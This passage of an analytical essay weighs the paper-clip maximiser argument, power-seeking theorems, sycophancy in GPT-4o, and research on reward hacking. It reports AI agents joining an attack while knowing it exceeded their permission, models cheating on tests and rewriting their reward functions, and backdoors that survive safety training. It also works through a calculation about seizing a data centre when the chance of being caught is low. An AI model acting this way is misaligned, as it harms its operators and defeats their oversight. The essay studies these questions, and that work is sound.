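Kinne objects that the method needs a known right answer, so it can measure how consistently a model performs on a benchmark but not whether the model stays in touch with reality in open-ended work. Another difficulty is that scattered actions can serve a steady aim, as when a burglar tries the front door on Monday and a window on Tuesday. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried many different tricks, often to get past the same imagined scorer.

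#### Whether a machine has to want anything

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* challenges the idea that a machine can have a goal without really wanting something. It criticises Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares for saying that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary", and argues that the answer affects what people should predict.

That is partly right. Treating Stockfish as something that wants to win predicts its moves on the board very well, but it would be a poor way to predict whether Stockfish will sabotage a rival's computer, which a desperate human player might consider. The important question for the paper-clip argument is whether a system's aims carry over from one setting to another, and researchers can test that without first settling whether the system feels anything.

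Another argument is that aims should become steadier as systems improve. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and pays a penny for every swap it likes. After three swaps, it has the drink it started with and is three pence poorer. An agent that gave its drinks consistent scores would not lose money this way. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace argues that such arguments show a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, partly because an agent has an incentive to reform its inconsistent preferences.

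*Against Instrumental Convergence* replies that most possible minds are not maximisers in the usual sense, even if some objective function can be found to fit any behaviour. For example, a machine that only twitches can be described as maximising a function that awards a point for each twitch, but that description gives the machine no reason to gather resources such as steel.

Both arguments can be right. It matters which minds people build, and companies pay for agents that can finish long jobs despite obstacles. Such an agent has to keep its aim while the job lasts, but it doesn't have to keep it forever, or prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of seizing the planet to a working factory. It is dangerous if it strongly pursues a wrong goal, but the strange calculations of a strict maximiser don't then predict what it will do.

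### Two meanings of intelligence

In the philosophy journal *Ratio*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for catastrophe relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". When people predict that machines will surpass humanity and escape its control, they mean general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. When they defend the orthogonality thesis, they mean skill at finding the means to a given end.

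Müller and Cannon think the argument fails on either meaning of "intelligence". A machine with general intelligence could reconsider its goal of making paper clips, so it might stop making them. A machine that was only good at finding ways to achieve its goal might keep that goal, but nobody has shown that it could outwit humanity. Müller and Cannon go further than the objection that a clever system would understand what people meant, because they think the system might also change its goal as a result.

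The best reply is that an agent can reason about its goal without changing that goal as a result. In Yudkowsky's story of the visitor who pays for paper clips, the planners could study moral philosophy whenever that helped production. They could master every argument against making paper clips and use those arguments only to predict who would object. An agent with such a broad ability to find ways to reach its goal might well outwit people, and that ability would not require it to adopt the values it had studied.

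Müller and Cannon can still say that nobody has shown such a combination to be stable. People are the best-known example of general intelligence, and they do revise their goals. The July agents are modest evidence against this view, since some of them wrote that the attack was outside their permission and carried on. They knew the limit and disobeyed it, although they were still far from outwitting humanity.

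In a letter that Alexander quotes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker also objects that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander answers with research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variance in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. He also cites a 2017 parody, which argues that because every object is big in some ways and small in others, no machine can be larger than a person, even though a cruise ship clearly is.

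This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent than a human" has no clear meaning, but it doesn't remove the need for experiments, which is Pinker's point. An agent that has to build laboratories and wait for results is slower and easier to notice than one that can work everything out in advance. The need for experiments therefore gives people more time to stop a machine, although it also gives the machine a reason to acquire laboratories.

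### What follows from a random goal

The basic idea of instrumental convergence is sound, and the dispute is about how much it can prove. *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. People who found it could tell that it had been designed without knowing what it was for, because such cables would serve many purposes. Schools depend on a similar fact when they teach children to read without knowing what jobs the children will do.

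The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested it with decision theory. He considered an agent with randomly selected desires and asked whether rationality alone would incline it towards some choices over others. He found that the agent leans towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and giving itself more choices later. He did not find a similar lean towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

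A bias of this kind can be slight. Suppose an agent has three options: two lead to definite outcomes, and the third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. If the four outcomes have random values between 0 and 1, the coin toss is the best option about 29 per cent of the time, and each definite outcome about 35 per cent. An observer who knew only that the agent was rational could predict its choice barely better than by guessing.

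Bostrom's defenders can reply that random desires are the wrong test, because nobody expects developers to choose goals at random. Developers will train agents to finish difficult projects, and computers, money and time help with most of those. This is a reasonable answer, but it replaces a claim about nearly all possible goals with a claim about what training produces, which needs its own evidence.

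#### Keeping a goal

Gallow accepts that agents have a tendency to preserve their goals, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies even this. Suppose an agent wants paper clips on Monday and staples from Tuesday onwards. Each day it does everything it should to get what it wants that day. Once it has dropped the goal of getting paper clips, it is no longer irrational for failing to pursue them. The paper concludes that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

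But Bostrom's argument is about an agent that has to choose whether to change its goal while it still has the old one. The timing problem is more convincing when a goal drifts without that choice. It may therefore weaken the claim that a machine is bound to guard its goal at every moment, while leaving Bostrom's argument intact for a machine that sees a change coming and can prevent it.

#### The power-seeking theorems

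The tendency to keep more choices available can be much stronger than the tendency to avoid a coin toss. Alex Turner and colleagues proved theorems about the first tendency in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), using Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell had used for his coffee robot. They defined the power of a state, roughly, as the average score an ideal agent could achieve from there across many possible goals.

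In a simple example, a robot can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among several others. If each final state is given a random value between 0 and 1, shutting down is worth 0.5 on average. The value of staying on depends on how many final states the robot can choose from.

| Final states available if the robot stays on | Average value of the best one | Share of goals that favour shutting down |
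|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1% |

The reasoning doesn't depend on the probability distribution of the values. If there are 99 alternatives to shutdown, any goal that ranks shutdown highest can be turned into one that favours staying on by swapping the value of shutdown with the value of any alternative. So for each arrangement of values that favours shutdown, there are 99 that favour staying on.

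On his website, turntrout, Turner places the 2019 debate between LeCun and Russell in the "pre-theoretic era" of instrumental convergence, before there was formal work like this.

One limit of the theorems, visible in the table, is that the result depends on treating shutdown as one state. If goals can also depend on whether the robot is switched off in the kitchen, the hall or the garage, there are three ways to be off. A robot that stays on also has three final states available, so half of all goals now favour shutting down, even though the robot and the switch haven't changed.

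The theorems also count possible goals without accounting for which ones training makes likely. A developer who rewards a model for stopping when asked may produce goals that would be very rare in a random draw. And the 2021 results concern optimal policies, which trained systems don't reliably follow. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the approach to non-optimal decision procedures that can be adjusted to steer towards many different outcomes. Even so, Turner has warned against using the original theorems to forecast what reinforcement learning will produce.

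#### Some power and all of it

Even if the theorems did describe trained systems, the philosopher David Thorstad would still object that an agent can benefit from power without seeking it, and can seek some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently. Catastrophe requires an agent to seek that much power, and a proof that an agent prefers to keep its options open doesn't show that it would.

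For example, suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of finishing a project with the computers it has. Renting more would raise this to 99 per cent. Seizing a whole data centre would raise it to 99.9 per cent if the agent were not caught, but there is a 5 per cent chance that people would catch it and shut it down. Seizing the data centre would therefore give it only about a 94.9 per cent chance of finishing, so even a strict maximiser would rent, which is a way of seeking power that harms nobody.

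If the chance of being caught fell below about 0.9 per cent, the same agent would seize the data centre. The best reply to Thorstad is therefore that a sufficiently capable agent could cross from modest to dangerous power-seeking without any change in its goal. But this reply assumes that the agent could become that hard to stop, and that it would cause a disaster to gain less than one percentage point. Instrumental convergence alone can't establish either assumption.

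### Whether an absurd story can prove anything

Many people dislike the paper-clip story simply because they find it silly. In *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), Erik J. Larson argues that people learn less about AI from such thought experiments than about their own intuitions and fears. He compares them with famous older ones. In 1714 the philosopher Leibniz asked readers to imagine a thinking machine as large as a mill. Someone who walked around inside would see parts pushing against each other, but nothing that explained a perception. At 16, Einstein wondered what the world would look like if he ran alongside a beam of light.

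Einstein's thought experiment gradually led to special relativity, which physicists could test, but philosophers still disagree about what Leibniz's mill shows. The paper-clip story is in the same position as the mill as long as nobody connects its premises to anything measurable.

The writer Mark O'Connell spent months listening to people who feared superintelligence. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) describes the paper-clip maximiser as "deliberately absurd". He didn't believe the scenario, but it fascinated him as a way of thinking about the rationalist mindset in Silicon Valley.

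Fear can distort a story. Nautilus' *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* examines the historian Yuval Noah Harari's account of GPT-4, in which the model had the idea of hiring a person to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots. In fact, researchers told the model to hire somebody, gave it a false name, a credit card and an account on a hiring site, and helped when it lost track. The model did invent the excuse that it had a vision impairment.

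Still, a story that appeals to people's fears can be true. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by a sceptic, recalls that in 1945 somebody asked whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. The physicists took the question seriously because two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and helium and release energy. They calculated a satisfactory margin of safety, and they could trust the answer because they understood the reactions fairly well. Nobody can yet do the equivalent calculation for a paper-clip maximiser, which is a reason to doubt both confident predictions of disaster and confident reassurance.

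#### Why paper clips

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called thought experiments of this kind *intuition pumps*, stories that lead people to a conclusion by making it feel obvious. He used many himself, but he advised readers to "turn the knobs" by changing the details one at a time to see which of them produce that feeling.

The best reason for choosing paper clips is that hardly anyone has feelings about them, so readers can concentrate on how an agent gets from its goal to the means. If the goal were human happiness, some readers would start to wonder whether a world of contented people on dopamine drips would be so terrible. If it were a cure for cancer, they might weigh the patients saved against the people killed. The argument still works just as well with a cure for cancer, so it doesn't depend on the goal being silly.

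The drawback of choosing a silly goal is that it makes the machine look like something only a fool would build. People who first hear the story with paper clips can easily reply, as LeCun does, that nobody would be so stupid.

Other changes to the story weaken the argument more. If the machine accepts any plan that is good enough, the conclusion is possible but no longer follows. If the machine has only a barista's abilities, the harm is limited to a scalded customer. A reader who finds the conclusion obvious in every version is probably responding to the mood of the story rather than to the argument.

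#### The crows of Puy du Fou

In *Alternative Thought Experiments for AI Safety*, McDonald suggests introducing the subject with a real event. Staff at Puy du Fou, a theme park in France, taught six rooks, members of the crow family, to pick up litter and drop it into a box that released a treat. Mostly this worked, but the birds, which wanted treats rather than clean grounds, sometimes dropped in pieces of wood instead.

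McDonald uses birds because newcomers often assume a superintelligent machine must have a moral sense, and then hear the paper-clip story as one about a machine that turns evil. Nobody assumes this about a crow, so the listener can see that the fault lies in how people set up the reward.

The example is good for teaching misspecification, but it is less clear-cut than McDonald suggests. He says that a crow may not know what counts as rubbish, but according to the report he quotes, the birds were trying to trick their trainer. Teaching a bird to recognise litter could help if it had mistaken wood for litter, but not if it had learned that the box also gives rewards for wood and was gaming the reward.

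Most of the paper-clip argument depends on superintelligence, though, and the crow story has none. The crows didn't take over the supply of treats or stop anyone from emptying the box, and the staff noticed the wood. Nothing in the story shows that a cleverer bird would do such things. McDonald knows this and doesn't mean the crows to replace the paper clips. He adds the orthogonality thesis as an assumption, then imagines people giving larger problems to more intelligent minds. That step brings back everything critics call fanciful, so the crows make the argument easier to understand but don't make its conclusion more probable.

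#### What a model has to include

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) offers a better test than realism, which is whether a simplified picture includes the thing the argument is about. Suppose Alice aims a rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A crude drawing might be enough to check Bob's argument even if it gets most of the physics wrong, but it has to show the Moon moving.

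Kovarik and colleagues apply this to the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the claim is true. They say a model can test the usual argument for it only if the agent can modify or dismantle almost anything in its surroundings and human extinction is a possible outcome. Giving the agent two actions labelled "help" and "harm" isn't enough. The agent must also have some way round the restrictions people place on it, such as working through other agents or doing something its designers didn't foresee.

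The barista with four listed actions fails this test, and so does the boat in CoastRunners, whose crashes have no bearing on whether humanity survives. The paper-clip story does better because it includes the whole planet. However, Kovarik and colleagues note that naive versions of such stories place the agent's objective function outside the universe. A real machine would store its goal in hardware it might damage or rewrite.

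The models that mathematicians can solve exactly tend to be small, and each of these requirements makes a model larger. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that current scientific methods can't detect the danger, if it exists. This is a more serious worry than the objection that paper clips are silly. The story can include everything the argument needs, but nobody can calculate what would happen in it.

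### Which premises survive

In a message reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker criticises arguments of this type as chains of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another". Arithmetic supports his complaint. If each of the five premises of the paper-clip argument has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 per cent.

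However, some steps can happen in several ways. Kovarik and colleagues list four ways for a powerful agent to get round restrictions: manipulating other agents, using tools or copies of itself, attacking the restrictions directly, and doing something nobody foresaw. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of working, at least one would work 76 per cent of the time. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that counting an argument's assumptions isn't enough to refute it.

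The complaints are strongest against the premise that the agent has a single final goal with no upper limit. Existing systems give little reason to expect such a goal, and the argument that capable agents could be dangerous is stronger without that premise. A capable agent with several goals could still do great harm if it gave people too little weight, though it might also leave them a tolerable share of resources.

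The orthogonality thesis still holds as a claim about which minds are possible, but Müller and Cannon have shown that it can't be used to predict what a generally intelligent machine would want. A weaker form of instrumental convergence also holds. Agents often have reason to keep their options open and to prevent changes to their goals, but the theorems don't show that a trained system will seize everything it can.

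The remaining premises are about the machine's power and whether people could stop it in time. Pinker's point about experiments counts against a sudden escape, but a slow one would still be possible if people kept giving the machine more access. How hard these systems are to stop depends on their abilities and the precautions of the people who run them, not on the paper-clip story.

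## The objection that the stories are too plausible

Some listeners find the stories so believable that they see nothing to be alarmed about. A robot that throws coffee because its owner rewarded speed sounds to them like an ordinary product fault. It might scald somebody, but the maker would fix it, and the accident would be no reason to fear the end of the world. Other critics find even the paper-clip story believable because they think it has already happened. They argue that companies have pursued a single number at everybody's expense for centuries, and that people who tell the story about future machines should worry about companies instead.

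### An ordinary fault

Trial and correction makes most products tolerably safe, but it works only if people can see the fault and notice it before it does much harm. The system must also not resist correction. The fix must address the cause, or the fault will come back in another form.

The barista easily meets the first three conditions but only just meets the fourth, because its owner needed three patches. The complaint is therefore correct about the barista, but real faults may not all be so convenient.

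OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, is a good test case. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the update, calls the updated model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear *sycophancy*.

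#### How the flattery got in

OpenAI trains the model on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but according to OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

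Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A frank answer earns 8 points on the main signal and 4 for pleasing the user, while a flattering one earns 5 and 9. If only the main signal counts, the frank answer wins by 8 to 5. A change that moves 15 per cent of the weight to pleasing users leaves the frank answer ahead, by 7.4 to 5.6. Three such changes together move 45 per cent, and the flattering answer wins by 6.8 to 6.2. Testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

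OpenAI tested the combined update, and the results generally looked good, both in its standard tests of the model's behaviour and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and released the update.

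The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

#### What each side can claim

People who see this as an ordinary fault can point out that it lasted less than a week. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second account to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block future releases.

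The update fits the four conditions less well. Users could see the fault, but the tests meant to catch it had missed it. The harm is hard to judge because nobody has counted how many of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week took bad advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the model endorsed harmful ideas, and OpenAI mentions risks to mental health. The third condition held completely, since the model could not stop OpenAI from withdrawing it.

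The fix removed the April changes, but people still tend to reward agreement. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) measured how far nine current AI systems shift a probability estimate towards the view or financial interest of the person asking. If a system's estimate is 60 per cent and the user hopes for a yes, the estimate can rise by at most 40 points, so an answer of 64 per cent scores 10 per cent. The nine systems' average scores ranged from 9 to 35 per cent. Nobody measured GPT-4o in this way in 2025, so the figures don't show whether sycophancy has become milder, only that it still occurs.

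OpenAI also made a version of the model's mistake by relying on what users liked. The thumbs-up button helped push the model towards flattery, and the company then released it partly because of the A/B test, which also measured what users liked. Critics who worry about institutions would say that the company's mistake is the one to study.

### Companies as slow machines

In December 2017 BuzzFeed News published *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang about a story Elon Musk had been telling. In Musk's version of the paper-clip maximiser, an AI told to pick strawberries covers the whole Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that a machine could solve problems beyond any human yet be unable to ask whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that machines without this kind of insight already existed and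 that "we just call them corporations".

Chiang granted that the people who run a company can reflect on what they are doing. But he argued that under capitalism they aren't rewarded for it, and they learn to replace their own judgement of what is good with whatever the market decides. Governments are supposed to restrain companies, but he thought they had left the internet almost entirely unregulated. He thought the people warning about AI were probably sincere, and he didn't accuse them of trying to distract the public, but he believed their fears reflected the attitudes of Silicon Valley and not a real threat. He was far more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

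Later that month another novelist, Charles Stross, gave a talk called *Dude, you broke the Future!* at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He said that corporations were "very old, very slow" AIs that had arrived between 1553 and 1844. Boing Boing (2017) reported that Stross, like Chiang, thought technology billionaires were projecting their fears of their own businesses onto computers.

Stross distinguishes between a company's overt goal, such as making cars or beer, and the goal all companies share of bringing in revenue. A company usually earns money by pursuing its overt goal, but sometimes it tries to change its surroundings so that it will earn money whether or not it pursues that goal. Car makers lobbied for laws that favoured cars, and cities spread out in ways that suited cars rather than trams. Stross describes the car, oil, road-building and insurance businesses together as a paper-clip-maximising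 ecosystem that kills about a million and a quarter people a year.

His account also shows where the comparison fails. In the 1950s a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years. By 2017 it lasted less than 20, largely because companies take one another over. The paper-clip maximiser is frightening because nothing can take it over.

#### What the comparison proves

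Scott Alexander's reply to Chiang, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), accepts that companies and hypothetical AIs both push relentlessly towards one goal and ignore most of what people value. But Alexander objects to treating this likeness as a reason to dismiss the AI. He says that fusion power plants would resemble stars, yet nobody concludes from this that there will never be fusion power.

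Alexander also uses the comparison to answer Chiang's question about insight. The people who make up Facebook all know that people enjoy spending time with friends offline, he argues, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. If he is right, companies can understand what people want without pursuing it, a combination Loosemore thought incoherent in a superintelligence. Chiang's essay then unintentionally makes the paper-clip story more believable.

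A separate charge is that the stories misdirect attention, which could be true even if the machines are dangerous. Chiang argues for this mainly by saying that friendly AI is more fun to think about than industry regulation. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that people would have regulated Facebook sooner if they had never heard of the paper-clip maximiser.

#### Watching time

Critics of technology companies often cite video recommenders, the programs that choose what a viewer sees next. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos mainly by clicks, which had rewarded misleading titles, and gave more weight to watch time. Critics say this replaced one bad proxy with another, because an hour that a viewer regrets counts as much as an hour they enjoyed. Some also say the recommender learned to lead people towards ever more extreme videos.

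Later research gives little support to the claim about extreme videos. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues tracked the browsing of more than a thousand Americans. Most visits to extremist channels came from a small group who already held resentful views about race or gender and often subscribed to such channels. YouTube rarely recommended the channels to anyone else. The data came from 2020, after YouTube had changed its recommendations to reduce the problem, so the results may partly reflect the success of that change. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that bots that followed only the recommendations viewed content that was less partisan, on average, than bots that copied real users'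 choices.

Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), supports the critics more. It compared the site's ranking, which favoured posts people were likely to react to, with a list of the newest posts. The ranking showed users more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and users didn't prefer the political posts it chose.

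These studies were mostly about politics, though, while the complaint about watching time is about how many hours people spend watching. A recommender could keep somebody up until three in the morning without changing their opinions.

#### Law, rivals and staff

Anyone who compares companies with AI systems also has to explain why companies haven't already destroyed everything. Part of the answer is that courts can fine or dissolve them, competitors can take their customers, and employees can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Companies weaken these checks, as Stross's example of lobbying shows, but have never been free of them.

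The law applies to an AI system only through the people responsible for it. Phan and colleagues write that AI agents have carried out several operations that would bring felony charges if a person did them. A court can punish a developer for this, but the threat of prison can't deter the agent as it might deter a manager.

Yann LeCun expected a second machine to be able to stop a rogue one, but when several language models ran competing vending machines, some fixed prices. Companies do that too, so AI systems differ from companies less in their rivals than in their staff. A company's employees have separate lives and consciences, so a bad order has to get past many different people, whereas copies of one model are likely to share its faults. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and none alerted a human.

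The checks on companies also depend partly on companies needing people. Stross points out that firms are rapidly automating their work and keep each person only while software can't do the job better. If AI agents replace the employees who might have objected, the company loses that restraint, and worries about companies become harder to separate from worries about AI.

### Calling one case unreal and the other harmless

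A listener can dismiss the barista as real but harmless and the paper-clip maximiser as harmful but unreal. Chiang comes close to this position. In *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Olsen reports Chiang's later argument that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more one examines its assumptions.

This pair of complaints is hard to answer with stories. If someone defends the paper-clip story by mentioning a boat that drove in circles, a listener can fairly reply that the boat hurt nobody, and then, when told what a more powerful system could do, that no such system exists. Connecting the two cases would require evidence that the same kind of error persists as systems become more capable and people become less able to correct them.

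#### Whether better systems game less

Some studies find that specification gaming shrinks as models improve. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 large programming tasks. In a database task, for example, the tests the agent could see checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly every model passed the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, but no model closed it. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But a weak programmer who tried honestly would also fail more of the hidden tests, so the gap may have shrunk partly because stronger models are more skilled.

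*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides similar evidence. It compares models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. With the better of two reward designs, the rate of gaming fell from 25.5 per cent in the smallest model to 11.9 per cent in the largest.

Other results suggest the opposite. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. More capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of one set of tasks. Phan and colleagues planted opportunities to cheat in many kinds of work, including mathematics, writing and protein design. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. On matched tasks, two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less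 than current models, even when they had found the opportunity.

Training seems to explain some of this. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained further mainly on worked examples took illegitimate shortcuts 0.6 per cent of the time, and the one trained by reinforcement learning did so 13.9 per cent of the time. The two also differed in other parts of their training, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four pairs of open models, where training in reasoning raised the rate by 32 to 170 per cent.

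Task difficulty matters too. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that most of the five models it covers gamed more as tasks got harder. Thaman found that models that almost never gamed standard tasks gamed harder versions more often. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that the rate of gaming fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models but showed no significant trend overall. They couldn't rule out that gaming had just moved to harder problems.

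That possibility would reconcile many of these findings. Suppose a model never cheats on a task it can do honestly and cheats on half of those it can't. If it can do 60 per cent of its tasks, it cheats on 20 per cent. A better model that can do 90 per cent of the same tasks cheats on only 5 per cent, which looks like progress. But people give better models harder work. Once the new model can do only 60 per cent of what they ask, it cheats on 20 per cent again, and its tasks now matter more. This doesn't explain why the older models in CheatBench cheated less on matched tasks, so the direction of the trend is still unclear.

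#### Whether correction keeps up

For now, correction often works. Thaman cut the rate of gaming by 87.7 per cent with simple changes to the test environment, such as removing files the models didn't need to read, and the models completed just as many tasks. Instructions help less reliably. Phan and colleagues found that telling agents not to cheat could reduce cheating substantially, but one model cheated more after a reminder to submit its own work. Agents that suspected their honesty was being tested didn't cheat less. In one episode, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step.

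Retraining doesn't always remove the problem either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. They did so less than 1 per cent of the time, but further training against gaming didn't eliminate the behaviour. The review calls the evidence on reward hacking a weak positive signal, because it is unclear whether models would behave like this under natural conditions.

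Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a way to measure whether correction keeps pace. Let N be a model's capability, with its size as a rough stand-in, and let B be the effort needed to keep one kind of fault below a fixed level. The proposed law is

B = a × N^α,

where a is a constant. If the resources for correction grow in proportion to N, correction gets easier when α is below 1 and falls behind when α is above 1. With α at 0.5, a model ten times as large needs about three times the effort. With α at 1.2, it needs about 16 times.

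Canale's first measurements, on open models with up to 72 billion parameters, are mildly encouraging. The exponent was about −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting the models' risky attitudes. For sycophancy it was 0.89, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below 1. Canale also trained the models to misbehave whenever a secret trigger appeared. When the trigger was known, a few hundred examples removed the behaviour, much as people could correct the barista because they could see the fault. Safety training that didn't target the trigger failed to remove the behaviour at four of the five model sizes.

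None of this settles what happens in the most capable systems, and Canale makes no claim about them. Results from small models can also mislead for a mathematical reason. Suppose the total effort is N^0.5 + 0.01 × N^1.5, because one fault is common but easy to correct and another is rare but quickly gets harder to correct as N grows. Between N = 1 and N = 10, the total grows as if α were about 0.54. Between 1,000 and 10,000, it grows as if α were about 1.46. A developer who had measured only the small models would have expected correction to get easier.
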